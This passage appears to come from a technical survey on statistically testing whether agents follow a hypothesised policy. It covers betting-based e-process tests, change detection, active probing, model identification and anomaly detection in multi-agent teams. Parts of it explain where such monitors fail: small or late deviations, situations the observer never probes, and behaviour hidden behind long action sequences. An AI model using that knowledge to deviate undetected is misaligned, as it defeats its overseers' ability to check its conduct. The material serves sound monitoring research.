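4. Therefore P/α ≤ 1, which means P ≤ α. This is true for every n, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α.

The proof doesn't require the actions to be independent, and the odds can change with the history. The observer doesn't need simulated actions. It can extend an interaction past its planned end, or pause and resume later. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) applies the same 1/α rule to language models.

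### Two ways to bet against a policy

If the observer has an alternative policy π′, it can use the likelihood ratio Eₜ(a) = π′(a | Hₜ)/π*(a | Hₜ) as its factor. Multiplying this ratio by π*(a | Hₜ) and summing over the actions gives the sum of the probabilities under π′, which is at most 1.

If it has a score in mind instead, it can bet that the agent will score lower than π* predicts:

Eₜ(a) = 1 + λ [s̄ₜ − sₜ(a)],

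where sₜ(a) is the term that action a would earn and s̄ₜ is the average term under π*. The bracket averages zero under π*, so the factor averages exactly 1. The number λ sets the size of the bet, and a negative λ bets on unusually high scores.

The factor must not fall below zero, which limits λ. In round 2 of the five-round example, the highest possible z₁ term is 1 and the expected term is 0.76, so λ can be at most 1/0.24, or about 4.2. The observer knows π*, so it can calculate this limit before the agent acts and reduce λ if necessary.

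The table shows the observer's wealth after each of the five rounds. One bet uses a uniform alternative, which gives each action probability 1/3. The others use z₁ with three values of λ. The last column is the average of those three.

| Round | Uniform alternative | z₁, λ = 1 | z₁, λ = 2 | z₁, λ = 4 | Average of the z₁ bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
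| 3 | 9.3 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 24.4 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 11.4 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 8.6 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 29.6 | 14.5 |

Every bet loses money in round 4, when agent 2 takes the action that π* rated most likely. The wealth from the bet with λ = 4 had already passed 20 in round 3, so an observer that had chosen this bet in advance would have rejected π* at the 5% level then. The rejection stands despite the later fall to 11.4, because Ville's inequality applies to the highest value the wealth ever reaches. No bet reaches 100, the threshold for the 1% level.

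In round 4, the uniform bet puts a third of the money on action 1, which needs no bet because π* rules it out. If the observer spreads its money over only the actions that π* allows, its final wealth is 12.9 instead of 8.6.

A score bet is also a likelihood ratio. In round 1, π* gives the actions probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. With λ = 4, the factors are 2.07, 3.40 and 0.07, and multiplying them by these probabilities gives 0.62, 0.34 and 0.04. The bet is therefore the likelihood ratio, against π*, for an agent that chooses with those new probabilities. Ramdas and colleagues show that any bet whose expected value is exactly 1 corresponds to some alternative in this way. With a score bet, the observer does not have to specify that alternative.

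### Choosing the size of the bet

An observer can report the 29.6 only if it chose λ = 4 before round 1. If it instead waited to see the agent's action in round 1 and then picked the best of the three values of λ, its wealth would be multiplied by 2.07 for action 1, 3.40 for action 2 and 0.77 for action 3. Against a faithful agent, it would turn a stake of 1 into 1.42 on average. If it did this in every round, with the same probabilities, its wealth would grow without limit even though the agent was faithful.

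The safe way to use several values of λ is to divide the initial stake equally among them and let each part grow separately. The total is the average in the last column, 14.5, which is valid because an average of e-processes is also an e-process. This total is always at least a third of what the best value of λ would have earned. The observer should divide the money only once. Dividing it equally again in every round would be the same as using λ = 2.33 throughout. That gives only 12.5, because money could not build up behind the most successful value.

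Alternatively, the observer can adjust λ as it learns. This is valid as long as each choice depends only on earlier rounds. Both methods also work for alternative policies. The observer can average the likelihood ratios of several candidates, or update its alternative policy before each action.

Betting too much can lose money even when the agent does deviate from π*. Suppose π* is a fair coin toss and the observer bets as if the agent plays heads with probability 0.6. The bet multiplies the observer's wealth by 1.2 after heads and by 0.8 after tails. If the agent's real probability of heads is 0.55, the gains and losses almost exactly cancel in the long run. If it is 0.52, the wealth typically shrinks by about 1.2% per round.

 

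Wealth grows fastest when the bet is the likelihood ratio of the policy that the agent actually follows. Ramdas and colleagues call this bet log-optimal because it maximises the expected logarithm of the wealth.

### The price of continuous validity

In the five-round example, the single planned test with z₁ gave a p-value of 0.0034 and rejected π* at the 1% level. The averaged z₁ bets do not reject π* even at the 5% level. The reciprocal of an e-process can be used as a p-value at any time, and here it is 1/14.5, or about 0.069.

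Suppose π* is a fair coin toss, and the agent plays heads with probability 0.6. A single one-sided test at the 1% level after 250 rounds would detect the deviation about 80% of the time. An observer that bets on exactly the right alternative would reach a wealth of 100 within those rounds only about two-thirds of the time. But it can stop as soon as it has enough evidence, and continue after round 250 if it doesn't. The single test is better if the interaction has a fixed length and the observer will act only at the end. If the observer could prevent harm by acting sooner, betting is usually better despite the lower chance of detection by round 250.

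When the length of the interaction is limited, the observer can recover some of the lost power by simulation. It runs π* many times from the beginning, records the highest wealth in each run, and uses a high quantile of those values as its threshold in place of 1/α. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded runs in a similar way to monitor language-model agents. Its null hypothesis is that a run will end in a correct answer. It has to estimate the likelihood ratio from data, so the usual threshold of 1/α offers no guarantee, and it instead sets the threshold from the highest values in past successful runs. Limiting false alarms to 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 such runs.

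### Testing for equilibrium

Gauthier and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) use bets to monitor several agents at once. The null hypothesis of their first test is that the agents are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could raise its average payoff by switching to another action while the others carry on as before. This test does not need a hypothesised policy. They assume that the agents draw their actions from the same joint strategy in every round, independently of the past.

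For each player and each alternative action, the observer calculates X, the player's actual payoff minus what the alternative would have earned against the same opponents. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and in equilibrium X averages at least zero, so 1 − λX is an e-value for any λ between 0 and 1. The observer runs one bet for every action of every player, m bets in total, and raises an alarm when any of them reaches m/α. For two players with two actions each and a 20% level (α = 0.2), the threshold is 4/0.2 = 20.

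The observer needs to know what each player would have earned from actions that player did not take, which may require a model of the game. The observer does not need to know the equilibrium strategies.

Gauthier and colleagues guarantee detection only if some switch would gain at least a margin η. They show why with an example in which a switch would gain exactly η in every round. The wealth then grows by a factor of 1 + λη per round and needs log b / log(1 + λη) rounds to reach a threshold b. With λ = 1 and b = 100, this is about 460 rounds for η = 0.01 and about 4,600 for η = 0.001. The limit on false alarms holds without the margin.

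The best λ against the least favourable payoffs is η itself. Since η is usually unknown, they spread the initial stake evenly over all values of λ from 0 to 1, and prove that the expected detection time is then at most

12 [log b + log(4/η) + log(3/2)] / η².

This bound can be very loose. For η = 0.05 and b = 40, it is about 40,700 rounds. In a simulated game with that margin and threshold, a test with a fixed λ of 0.1 needed about 775 rounds on average, and larger bets needed fewer. The payoffs in that game were much more favourable to the observer than the worst case.

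The false alarm rates in the simulations stayed within their limits. With equilibrium play and a 20% level, the test raised a false alarm in 1% of 300 runs with λ = 0.05 and in 15.3% with λ = 0.4.

In a larger experiment, twenty players played rock-paper-scissors against one another. Fifteen chose evenly among the three moves, while five played rock 60% of the time. Most alarms flagged the fifteen even players, because playing paper had become profitable for them. The test correctly detects that the group is out of equilibrium, but an alarm does not identify who caused it. An observer who wants to find the players who deviated should instead test each player against the even policy.

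With 60 bets running, the threshold m/α was 300, and the first alarm took 2,025 rounds on average. Gauthier and colleagues reduced this to 1,248 rounds by controlling the false discovery rate (the expected share of alarms that are false) instead of the probability of any false alarm. Using the first 50 rounds to select the ten most suspicious cases, and testing only those on later rounds, reduced it further to 802.

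### How long detection takes

In a stochastic game, the players' actions also affect a changing state, such as the positions of players on a field. To check for equilibrium, the observer would need to know what would have happened along paths the players never took. Gauthier and colleagues therefore test compliance with a specified policy π*, using the likelihood ratio between an alternative policy and π*. With n players, the threshold for this ratio is n/α.

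They bound the expected detection time when the agent follows the alternative:

expected rounds ≤ (log b + C) / KL.

Here b is the threshold, and C is the most that a single action can change the log wealth. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₐ π′(a) log [π′(a)/π*(a)], averaged over the states that the deviating agent visits. It equals the average growth in log wealth per round. The bound is therefore the sum of the distance to the threshold and an allowance for overshooting it, divided by this growth rate.

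For the fair-coin hypothesis at the 1% level, log b = 4.61. Against an agent that plays heads with probability 0.6, C is 0.22 and KL is 0.0201, so detection takes at most about 240 rounds on average. Against an agent that plays heads with probability 0.55, C is 0.11 and KL is 0.0050, so the limit rises to about 940 rounds. Halving the deviation from 0.5 therefore raises the limit about fourfold.

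This is a general pattern. If an agent follows π* with probability 1 − ε and another policy π′ with probability ε in each round, then for small ε the divergence is approximately

(ε²/2) Σₐ [π′(a) − π*(a)]² / π*(a),

so the detection time grows in proportion to 1/ε².

The bound needs a correction when states persist. The proof assumes that the next state has the same distribution after every history, which is not generally true in a stochastic game. Suppose a game has two states and switches between them with probability 1/10,000 in each round. The agent tosses a fair coin in one state, as hypothesised, and plays heads with probability 0.6 in the other. The average divergence is half of 0.0201, so the formula gives an expected detection time of about 480 rounds. But half the time the game starts in the state where the agent complies, and the observer must wait 10,000 rounds on average before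 the agent deviates. The expected detection time is therefore at least 5,000 rounds.

The formula is correct for the coin examples, where the divergence is the same in every round, and also when KL stands for the smallest divergence after any history. For a finite number of states, an extra constant that reflects how long the states persist would make the general version correct, and detection time would still grow in proportion to log b.

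Gauthier and colleagues tested the 1/ε² pattern in two simulated games. The first was soccer on a 5 × 4 grid, in which an attacker carries a ball past a defender whose moves fail a quarter of the time. They computed equilibrium policies and mixed in enough random play to give every action a probability of at least 1%. The deviating attacker sometimes switched to a timid policy, which moved 90% of the probability of advancing to retreating or waiting. They tried values of ε from 0.05 to 0.5, with 150 runs at each value and a threshold of 20. Detection times followed the predicted 1/ε² curve. The researchers fitted the curve's height to the result at ε = 0.5, so the experiment confirms the scaling but not the constant.

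The observer knew ε in the soccer game but not in the second game, where three predators hunted a prey on a 10 × 10 grid. Under π*, each predator would move at random, but one of them secretly mixed in moves towards the prey. The observer therefore divided its stake equally among likelihood ratios for ε = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Detection times still followed the 1/ε² pattern.

Dividing the wealth delays detection only a little if one of the candidates is right. With five equal shares, the observer has at least a fifth of the wealth they would have had by betting everything on the correct candidate, so the bound grows by log 5 / KL. In the 60/40 coin example, that adds about 80 rounds to the 240. The candidates must include small deviations, though, because a bet on a deviation more than about twice the real one tends to lose money.

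The evidence can be very uneven within a single run. In one run of the predator-prey game, the suspect's ε was 0.6, and the observer's wealth reached 30.2 after eight actions, well past the threshold. The suspect then made a move that is rare under the chase policy, and the wealth would have fallen to 8.4 if the observer had kept betting.

### Agents that change policy midway

Gauthier and colleagues assume that any deviation is present from the start. An agent may instead comply for a long time and then change, perhaps because someone has updated its software. The evidence from the compliant period then delays detection.

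Suppose the observer bets on the 60/40 agent, but the agent tosses a fair coin for the first 1,000 rounds. The observer's log wealth falls by about 0.0204 per round, so after 1,000 rounds the observer typically has around a billionth of a unit left. If the agent then switches to 60/40, the observer must recover this loss before building wealth towards 100. Detection takes about 1,250 rounds after the change, compared with at most 240 if the agent had deviated from the start. The prefix average in the 2015 algorithm has a similar weakness, because it gives late rounds little weight.

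One remedy is to test only a window of recent rounds, but its length is hard to choose. Over 250 rounds, the bet on a 60/40 agent gains about 5.0 in log wealth on average, just above the 4.6 needed to reach 100. Against a 55/45 agent, even the best bet gains only about 1.25 over the same number of rounds, so the observer would usually miss the change. A much longer window would contain too much old evidence to detect the change to 60/40 quickly. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) note in *E-detectors* that the best length depends on the size of the change, which is unknown. A moving window also starts a new test in every round, so a threshold of 1/α no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

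Another remedy is to restart the bet whenever it is losing. In the CUSUM procedure (short for cumulative sum), the observer tops its wealth up to 1 whenever it has fallen below that:

Mₜ = Eₜ × max(Mₜ₋₁, 1).

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure starts a new one-unit bet in every round and adds up the wealth of all the bets:

Mₜ = Eₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + 1).

Both totals are always at least as large as the wealth from a bet started when the change occurred. The compliant period before the change therefore cannot delay detection, however long it was.

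Adding new money changes the guarantee against false alarms. After t rounds, the Shiryaev–Roberts observer has put in t units, so its expected total under π* is at most t. More generally, if it stops at a time that depends on the evidence, its expected total is at most the expected number of rounds. Shin and colleagues call any process with this property an e-detector. An observer that stops when its total reaches b has at least b then, so the expected number of rounds before a false alarm, called the average run length, is at least b. The same guarantee covers CUSUM because its total is never larger than the Shiryaev–Roberts total.

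An observer that wants to limit the probability of any false alarm can instead split its one unit of money among bets that start in different rounds. For example, it could reserve 1/(k(k + 1)) for the bet that starts in round k. These shares add up to 1, so Ville's inequality still applies. The table compares the methods for an agent that complies for 1,000 rounds and then switches to 60/40.

| Method | Threshold | Guarantee if the agent never changes | Average delay after the change |
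|---|---|---|---|
| One bet from round 1 | 100 | At most a 1% chance of any false alarm | About 1,250 rounds |
| Stake divided among starting times | 100 | At most a 1% chance of any false alarm | At most about 930 rounds |
| CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts | 1,000 | At least 1,000 rounds on average before a false alarm | At most about 350 rounds |
| CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts | 1,000,000 | At least 1,000,000 rounds on average before a false alarm | At most about 700 rounds |

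The delay grows with the logarithm of the threshold, so raising the threshold a thousandfold only doubles the delay. The guarantee can be very conservative. In this example, CUSUM with a threshold of 1,000 would run for tens of thousands of rounds on average before a false alarm. An observer that can simulate π* could therefore choose a lower threshold and detect the change sooner.

Restarts also work with score bets, so the observer does not need to know what the new policy will be. Shin and colleagues illustrate this with the points difference in each of the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball games. They assumed only that the difference never exceeded 80 points, and looked for a rise in its average from −1 or below to more than 1. With a threshold of 1,000 games, which is more than ten seasons, their detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the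 team.

*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that limiting the probability of any false alarm often delays detection more than controlling the average run length does. The right choice depends on what follows an alarm. If an engineer will only check the logs, occasional false alarms are acceptable in exchange for faster detection. If an alarm leads to an accusation against the operator, the observer should limit the probability of ever raising a false one and accept the longer delay.

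## Which deviations the test can detect

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested their algorithm on two kinds of simulated agent. It rejected almost all false hypotheses about agents that ignored the observer's actions, but failed to reject many false hypotheses about agents that responded to them.

### Agents that ignore the observer

In the first experiment, the agent followed a "random behaviour", which is a new set of arbitrary action probabilities for each round. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy made each set by drawing a number between 0 and 1 for every action and dividing each number by the total. They ran 1,000 interactions of 10,000 rounds each. In half, π* was the agent's true policy, and in the other half it was an unrelated random behaviour. They repeated this with 2, 10 and 20 actions and with N = 10, 50 and 100 simulated sequences, at a significance level of 0.01.

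They measured accuracy, the percentage of rounds in which the algorithm made the correct decision. With N = 50, most combinations of scores came close to 100%, whatever the number of actions. The frequency score z₃ did very badly on false hypotheses when used alone, but adding z₁ or z₂ fixed this. Over many rounds, random behaviours use every action about equally often, so comparing only overall frequencies cannot distinguish one from another.

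Two unrelated random behaviours differ substantially in most rounds, although Albrecht and Ramamoorthy regard them as hard to tell apart because every action is always possible and the agents don't react to anything. With two actions, the average z₁ term is 0.886 for a faithful agent and 0.75 for an unrelated one. This gap is about 0.64 standard deviations per round, so the algorithm should reject a typical false hypothesis after roughly 40 rounds. With twenty actions the gap is slightly larger, at about 0.7 standard deviations, which explains why extra actions did no harm. An agent that followed π* except in a random 5% of rounds would be much harder to detect, because the gap would be a twentieth as large. Detection would take about 400 times as long, well beyond the 10,000 rounds simulated.

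The combination of z₂ and z₃ became much slower at detecting deviations as the number of actions grew, probably because the two scores are weighted equally. With two actions, chance makes z₃ vary about three times as much as z₂, but with twenty actions it varies about 35 times as much and hides the change in z₂. Combining z₁ and z₃ avoids this problem because they vary by similar amounts.

Truemax, which favours the score with the largest difference, performed much like equal weights. Truemin, which favours the score with the smallest difference, sped up the combination of z₂ and z₃ but made other combinations worse. Average accuracy was 90% even with N = 10. Raising N to 50 improved accuracy by up to 10%, and raising it to 100 made almost no further difference. A significance level of 0.05 changed the results by only a few percentage points, and Albrecht and colleagues report that most of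 this change came early in the interaction.

### What the accuracy figures leave out

Accuracy is an average over rounds, so it does not show in how many interactions the algorithm rejected a true hypothesis at least once. Suppose accuracy on true hypotheses was 99%. The 500 interactions contain five million decisions, so 50,000 would be wrong. The algorithm might have made all of these errors by rejecting π* in every round of five interactions, or by rejecting it in 100 rounds of every interaction.

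Armitage, McPherson and Rowe analysed repeated tests on normally distributed data. With 100 checks at the 5% level, each check has a 95% chance of accepting a true hypothesis, but the test rejects 37.4% of true hypotheses at least once. This rate is probably lower for the 2015 algorithm, because its statistic changes slowly and its density ratio is conservative, but neither version of the paper reports it.

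For false hypotheses, accuracy does not distinguish slow rejection from failure to reject. Over 10,000 rounds, an accuracy of 90% could mean that the algorithm took 1,000 rounds to reject each hypothesis, or that it rejected nine out of ten at once and never rejected the tenth. Accuracy also depends on the length of the interaction. A delay of 100 rounds lowers it by one percentage point over 10,000 rounds, but in an interaction of 100 rounds the test would miss the deviation altogether. An observer choosing a test would learn more from the share of true hypotheses the test ever rejects and how long it takes to reject false ones.

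### Agents that respond to the observer

In the second experiment, the players adapted to each other. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used 78 two-player games with two actions per player, and ran ten 10,000-round interactions per game for each of three classes of agent. Evolved decision trees were deterministic, evolved neural networks chose at random with probabilities that depended on past play, and "leader-follower-trigger" agents included deterministic and random behaviour. A false π* came from the same class as the agent's true policy.

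The algorithm usually kept true hypotheses, but it often kept false ones too. Changing the scores or the number of simulated sequences made almost no difference, so the problem was in the evidence.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy use the decision trees to explain why the test can miss some deviations. Each node of a tree corresponds to a past action of the observer, so the observer's choices determine which branches it sees. For example, a tree that looks at the observer's last two actions, each of which is C or D, has four branches, for CC, CD, DC and DD. An observer that always plays C sees only the CC branch. If π* is wrong only about DD, it predicts every action correctly, and no score can reveal the error. Since the trees are deterministic, one wrong prediction should be enough to reject π*, so the false trees that survived presumably made no mistakes on the path actually played.

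Albrecht and Ramamoorthy then repeated the experiment with an observer that acted at random. Accuracy on false hypotheses improved significantly, especially for decision trees. It remained relatively low for neural networks, partly because two different networks can have almost identical action probabilities. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy caution that acting at random may not explore a policy well enough.

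Random play can take a very long time to reveal a deviation that only a long sequence of actions triggers. An observer that chooses between C and D by tossing a fair coin takes on average 6 rounds to produce two Ds in a row, 2,046 to produce ten and about two million to produce twenty. If the observer suspects that the agent will change its behaviour after twenty Ds in a row, it can test this in far fewer rounds by deliberately playing D twenty times.

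### Passive watching and active probing

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy call their method passive because the observer doesn't choose its actions to test the hypothesis. A probe is an action or prompt that the observer chooses because the hypothesised policy and a rival policy would respond to it differently.

Suppose a delivery robot meets the observer at a doorway in every round, and the observer either steps aside or blocks the way. Both π* and a rival policy π′ send the robot through when the observer steps aside, and they differ only when the observer blocks the way.

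| Observer | Robot | Probability under π* | Probability under π′ | Likelihood ratio, π′ to π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps aside | Goes through | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blocks the way | Pushes past | 0.005 | 0.9 | 180 |
| Blocks the way | Waits | 0.995 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

If the observer always steps aside, each round multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1, so the observer learns nothing even after a thousand rounds. If the observer blocks the way once, a robot that follows π′ will push past with probability 0.9. A push raises the ratio to 180, above the threshold of 100 for rejecting π* at the 1% level. If the robot waits instead, the ratio falls to about a tenth, and the observer then needs to see two pushes to pass the threshold.

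Probing does not increase the false alarm rate of such a test, provided the observer chooses each probe before seeing the response. The choice can depend on everything the observer has seen so far, because under π* the likelihood ratio for the next action still averages at most 1 for any probe. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) relies on the same property to choose each question based on the model's past answers.

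### The cost of a probe

A probe can damage the relationship it investigates. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The observer and the agent have both always cooperated. The agent may cooperate unconditionally or play tit-for-tat, copying the observer's previous move.

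With 100 rounds left, the observer could defect once, cooperate once while it waits for the agent's reply, and then decide how to continue. If the agent cooperates unconditionally, the observer can defect from then on and score 198 points more than by cooperating throughout. If the agent plays tit-for-tat, the observer loses only 1 point by probing. The probe is worthwhile if the observer thinks the probability of unconditional cooperation is above about 0.5%.

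The calculation changes if the alternative to an unconditional cooperator is an agent that defects forever after the observer defects once. Probing such an agent loses the observer 197 points, so the probe is worthwhile only if the probability that the agent cooperates unconditionally is about one half or more.

David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch designed agents that weigh such costs. In *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (1997), they reported that exploring an opponent's behaviour could significantly improve an agent's results in this game. In their 1998 method, the agent keeps a probability distribution over models of its opponent and values each action by its long-run contribution to both payoff and knowledge of the opponent's strategy. This method beat other ways of exploring. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy compare their own method with active exploration, using Carmel and Markovitch's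 journal article, *Exploration Strategies for Model-based Learning in Multi-agent Systems* (1999), as the main example. They object that this approach requires a lot of computation and restricts the form of the hypotheses, for instance to deterministic finite-state machines. Their passive test can take any policy as π*.

The observer could combine the two methods by using a limited set of rival policies to choose its probes, then testing π* with a method that places no restriction on the agent's true policy. A poor set of rivals would lead to uninformative probes but would not make false alarms more likely.

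### Choosing the most informative probe

Statisticians studied how to choose probes long before anyone applied the idea to software agents. *Active Hypothesis Testing for Quickest Anomaly Detection* (2014) explains that the tester does not choose the source of the data in Wald's sequential test, whereas Herman Chernoff in 1959 let the tester choose a new experiment at each step. *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2012) lists medical diagnosis and underwater inspection as applications.

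Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli (2012), in *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing*, describe Chernoff's test for any finite number of hypotheses. Applied to policies, it works as follows:

1. Find the policy that makes the responses so far most likely.
2. For each available probe, calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that policy's response probabilities and those of each rival.
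3. Choose the probe, or random mixture of probes, that makes the smallest of these divergences as large as possible.
4. Stop when the leading policy is ahead of every rival by a chosen likelihood ratio.

The divergence is the average gain in log evidence from one use of the probe. Step 3 focuses on the smallest divergence because the rival hardest to exclude determines how long the test takes. When the permitted error probability is very small, the expected number of probes is approximately the logarithm of 1 over that probability, divided by the divergence from step 3, and no other test can achieve a lower expected number in the limit.

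The tester needs a mixture of probes when no single probe separates the leading policy from every rival. If one probe separates it only from π₁ and another only from π₂, the tester has to use both.

The best probe can also depend on which policy is true. Suppose an agent answers "yes" to probe X with probability 0.01 under π* and 0.5 under π′, while for probe Y the two probabilities are reversed. If the agent follows π′, each use of X adds an average of 1.61 to the log evidence against π*, and each use of Y adds 0.64. Rejecting π* at the 1% level takes about four uses of X, or seven or eight of Y. If the agent follows π* and the observer wants to rule out π′, Y is the better probe by the same margin. An auditor trying to expose a deviation may therefore need different probes from an operator trying to rule one out.

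Chernoff's guarantee concerns very long tests. In *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, Chernoff (1973) acknowledges that his rule gives an early guess as much weight as one based on a lot of data, so its first experiments can be uninformative. He cites simulations by Meeter, Pirie and Blot, in which the tester had to find the one odd coin in a group or match three normal populations to their known means. With error probabilities of around 5%, Box and Hill's method did better than Chernoff's rule. Their method uses an approximation to choose the experiment expected to reduce uncertainty about the hypotheses the most.

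Chernoff's original proof also assumes that every experiment separates every pair of hypotheses. The doorway example violates this assumption because stepping aside separates none of them. Nitinawarat and colleagues avoid the assumption by having the tester occasionally pick an experiment at random, regardless of which hypothesis is currently leading.

Observers can rarely probe in every round. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) gives a rule for the resulting delay in a betting test that chooses which prompts to draw. If one way of drawing prompts provides half as much information per draw as the best way, it needs about twice as many draws. By the same reasoning, an observer that blocks the robot's way in one round out of ten needs about ten times as many rounds as one that always blocks it.

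### Building probes to identify a model

Chernoff's tester starts with a list of experiments, but someone first has to write the prompts or build the test environments. *Identifying Intelligent Processes via Online Sequential Testing* (Das and Gupta, 2026) includes this stage. Its evaluator knows that a black-box interface runs one of M candidate language models and has to find out which.

In the outer stage, the evaluator decides which probes to build. Each probe has a one-off cost, and the evaluator sorts the responses to it into a few categories, such as success and failure. A probe separates two models if the absolute differences between their category probabilities add up to at least a margin η. The evaluator needs the cheapest set in which at least one probe separates each pair of models, which is a weighted set cover problem. Suppose the candidate models are A, B and C. An arithmetic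 probe costing 2 separates A from B and from C, a trivia probe costing 1 separates B from C, and a simulated office costing 5 separates all three pairs. The evaluator should build the first two, for a total cost of 3.

In the inner stage, the evaluator uses these probes on the unknown model. Das and Gupta prove an upper bound with a knockout tournament. The evaluator compares the first two candidates using a probe that separates them, keeps the one that fits the responses better, and compares it with the next candidate. With error probability δ, the whole tournament needs at most

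(M − 1) ⌈(8/η²) log((M − 1)/δ)⌉

evaluations, where the brackets mean rounding up. For ten models, η = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this is 1,503. Doubling the margin to 1 reduces it to 378, so a more expensive probe that separates the models better may pay for itself.

The evaluator has to learn the candidates' response probabilities by sampling, which can take far more data. Das and Gupta use two margins, because no finite sample can reliably show which side of a single threshold a borderline pair falls on. For ten models, 20 possible evaluations with two response categories each, margins of 0.5 and 0.75, and a 5% chance of failure, their formula requires 3,041 samples for each model on each evaluation, or about 608,000 in total. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, and they report no experiments showing how many samples are enough in practice.

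The method assumes that the unknown model is on the list. If it isn't, the tournament still produces a winner, so an evaluator who isn't sure the list includes the model should treat the winner as a hypothesis and test it on new responses. Das and Gupta also assume that every evaluation starts in a fresh context, which rules out probes that depend on a long shared history, such as the twenty Ds in a row.

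### Situations the observer never creates

However well an observer chooses its probes, they test the policy only in the situations they create. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that an agent's behaviour elsewhere can remain unpredictable even under strong assumptions about how it chooses. The paper assumes that the agent chooses whatever its internal model of the world predicts will give the highest average payoff, and that the model's predictions about each decision are correct in the environment where the observer has watched the agent.

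In one example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Of the five equally common kinds of patient, two have healthy blood pressure without help. The observer has complete data on how well both treatments work in this population. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The example includes two internal models that fit all the data but differ on how the other three kinds of patient would respond.

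| Kinds of patient cured when blood pressure is healthy | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy without help (both models) | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Healthy only with the drug, first model | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Healthy only with the drug, second model | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| All patients on the drug, first model | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| All patients on the drug, second model | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

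An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1 for patients on the drug, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0. Watching an AI treat more patients who are not on the drug could never show which model it has.

Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out at least one decision in a new environment of this kind. To meet it in the medical example, with the same cure rates, more than two-thirds of the observed patients would need to have healthy blood pressure, but only 40% do. If the agent learns that something has changed but the observer does not know how it will interpret the change, the observer cannot use any past behaviour to rule out a decision. Data from several environments narrow the possibilities. In the example, trying the second drug on a sample of patients would establish how patients respond to each treatment, and therefore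 which one the AI would choose.

An observer with a complete π* has a prediction for every situation, including those it has never created. Its confidence in the predictions for untested situations must come from something other than the test, such as evidence that the operator installed the reference program.

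## Monitoring members of a multi-agent system

Teams of robots or software agents often have no written policy to test a member against. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents learn by trial and error to maximise a shared reward, and each agent's policy is stored in a neural network. The network's inputs are the agent's own observations, most of which its teammates cannot see. If a sensor fails after training, or someone tampers with one agent, the others can detect the problem only from that agent's actions.

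In *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023), each agent learns to predict its teammates' actions. The learned predictor replaces the hypothesised policy π*.

### Learning how a teammate normally acts

The team first learns its policies. With those fixed, each agent trains one recurrent neural network (a network with a memory of earlier inputs) for each teammate. At every step, the network takes the agent's own observations so far and gives a probability for each of the teammate's possible actions. Kazari and colleagues trained the networks on 20,000 episodes (complete runs of the task) of normal play. A team of ten needs 90 networks, because each agent watches nine others.

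Even a perfect predictor of this kind would only average the teammate's policy over everything the teammate might be seeing, so different policies can look the same from outside, as with the card player. Suppose an obstacle that the observer cannot see is equally likely to be on the left or the right. A faulty teammate that always turns towards it will look the same to the observer as one that always turns away. Kazari and colleagues therefore warn that agents cannot be expected to detect faults in one another if their observations overlap too little.

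The observer scores the teammate's last w actions:

cₜ = (1/w) Σᵣ log [pᵣ(aᵣ) / maxₐ pᵣ(a)], for r from t − w + 1 to t.

Each term is the logarithm of a z₁ term, so the highest possible score is 0. The observer raises an alarm if the score ever falls below a threshold.

Taking logarithms gives very unlikely actions much more influence. Suppose a teammate takes the most likely action in 19 of 20 steps, but once takes an action with probability 0.001 when the most likely one had probability 0.6. The average z₁ term is still 0.95, close to its maximum, but the logarithmic score falls to −0.32, entirely because of that one action.

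The threshold here is fixed, whereas Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test compares the score with what π* itself would produce. The fixed threshold makes this test stricter in some situations than in others. If the predictor gives two actions probability 0.5 each, a faithful teammate always scores 0. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.1, a faithful teammate scores −0.22 on average. Subtracting each term's expected value, as the statistic Z does, would correct for this.

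### Detection in simulated teams

Kazari and colleagues tried the method in three kinds of game. In two StarCraft II scenarios, a team of units fights an opposing team. In a predator-prey game, three agents hunt a prey, and in a foraging game, five agents collect food on an 8 × 8 grid. In one attack, the attacker took over an agent's actions and chose them to minimise the team's reward. In another, the attacker distorted the agent's observations so that the agent itself chose bad actions.

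The researchers tried many thresholds, and for each they measured the share of attacked episodes and the share of normal episodes that raised an alarm at any step. Because these shares count whole episodes, they account for repeated checking, unlike the accuracy figures from 2015. The area under the resulting curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked episode looks more abnormal than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

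| Environment | Team size | AUC when the attack controls actions | AUC when the attack distorts observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, "2s3z" | 5 | 1 | 0.999 |
| StarCraft II, "MMM" | 10 | 1 | 0.999 |
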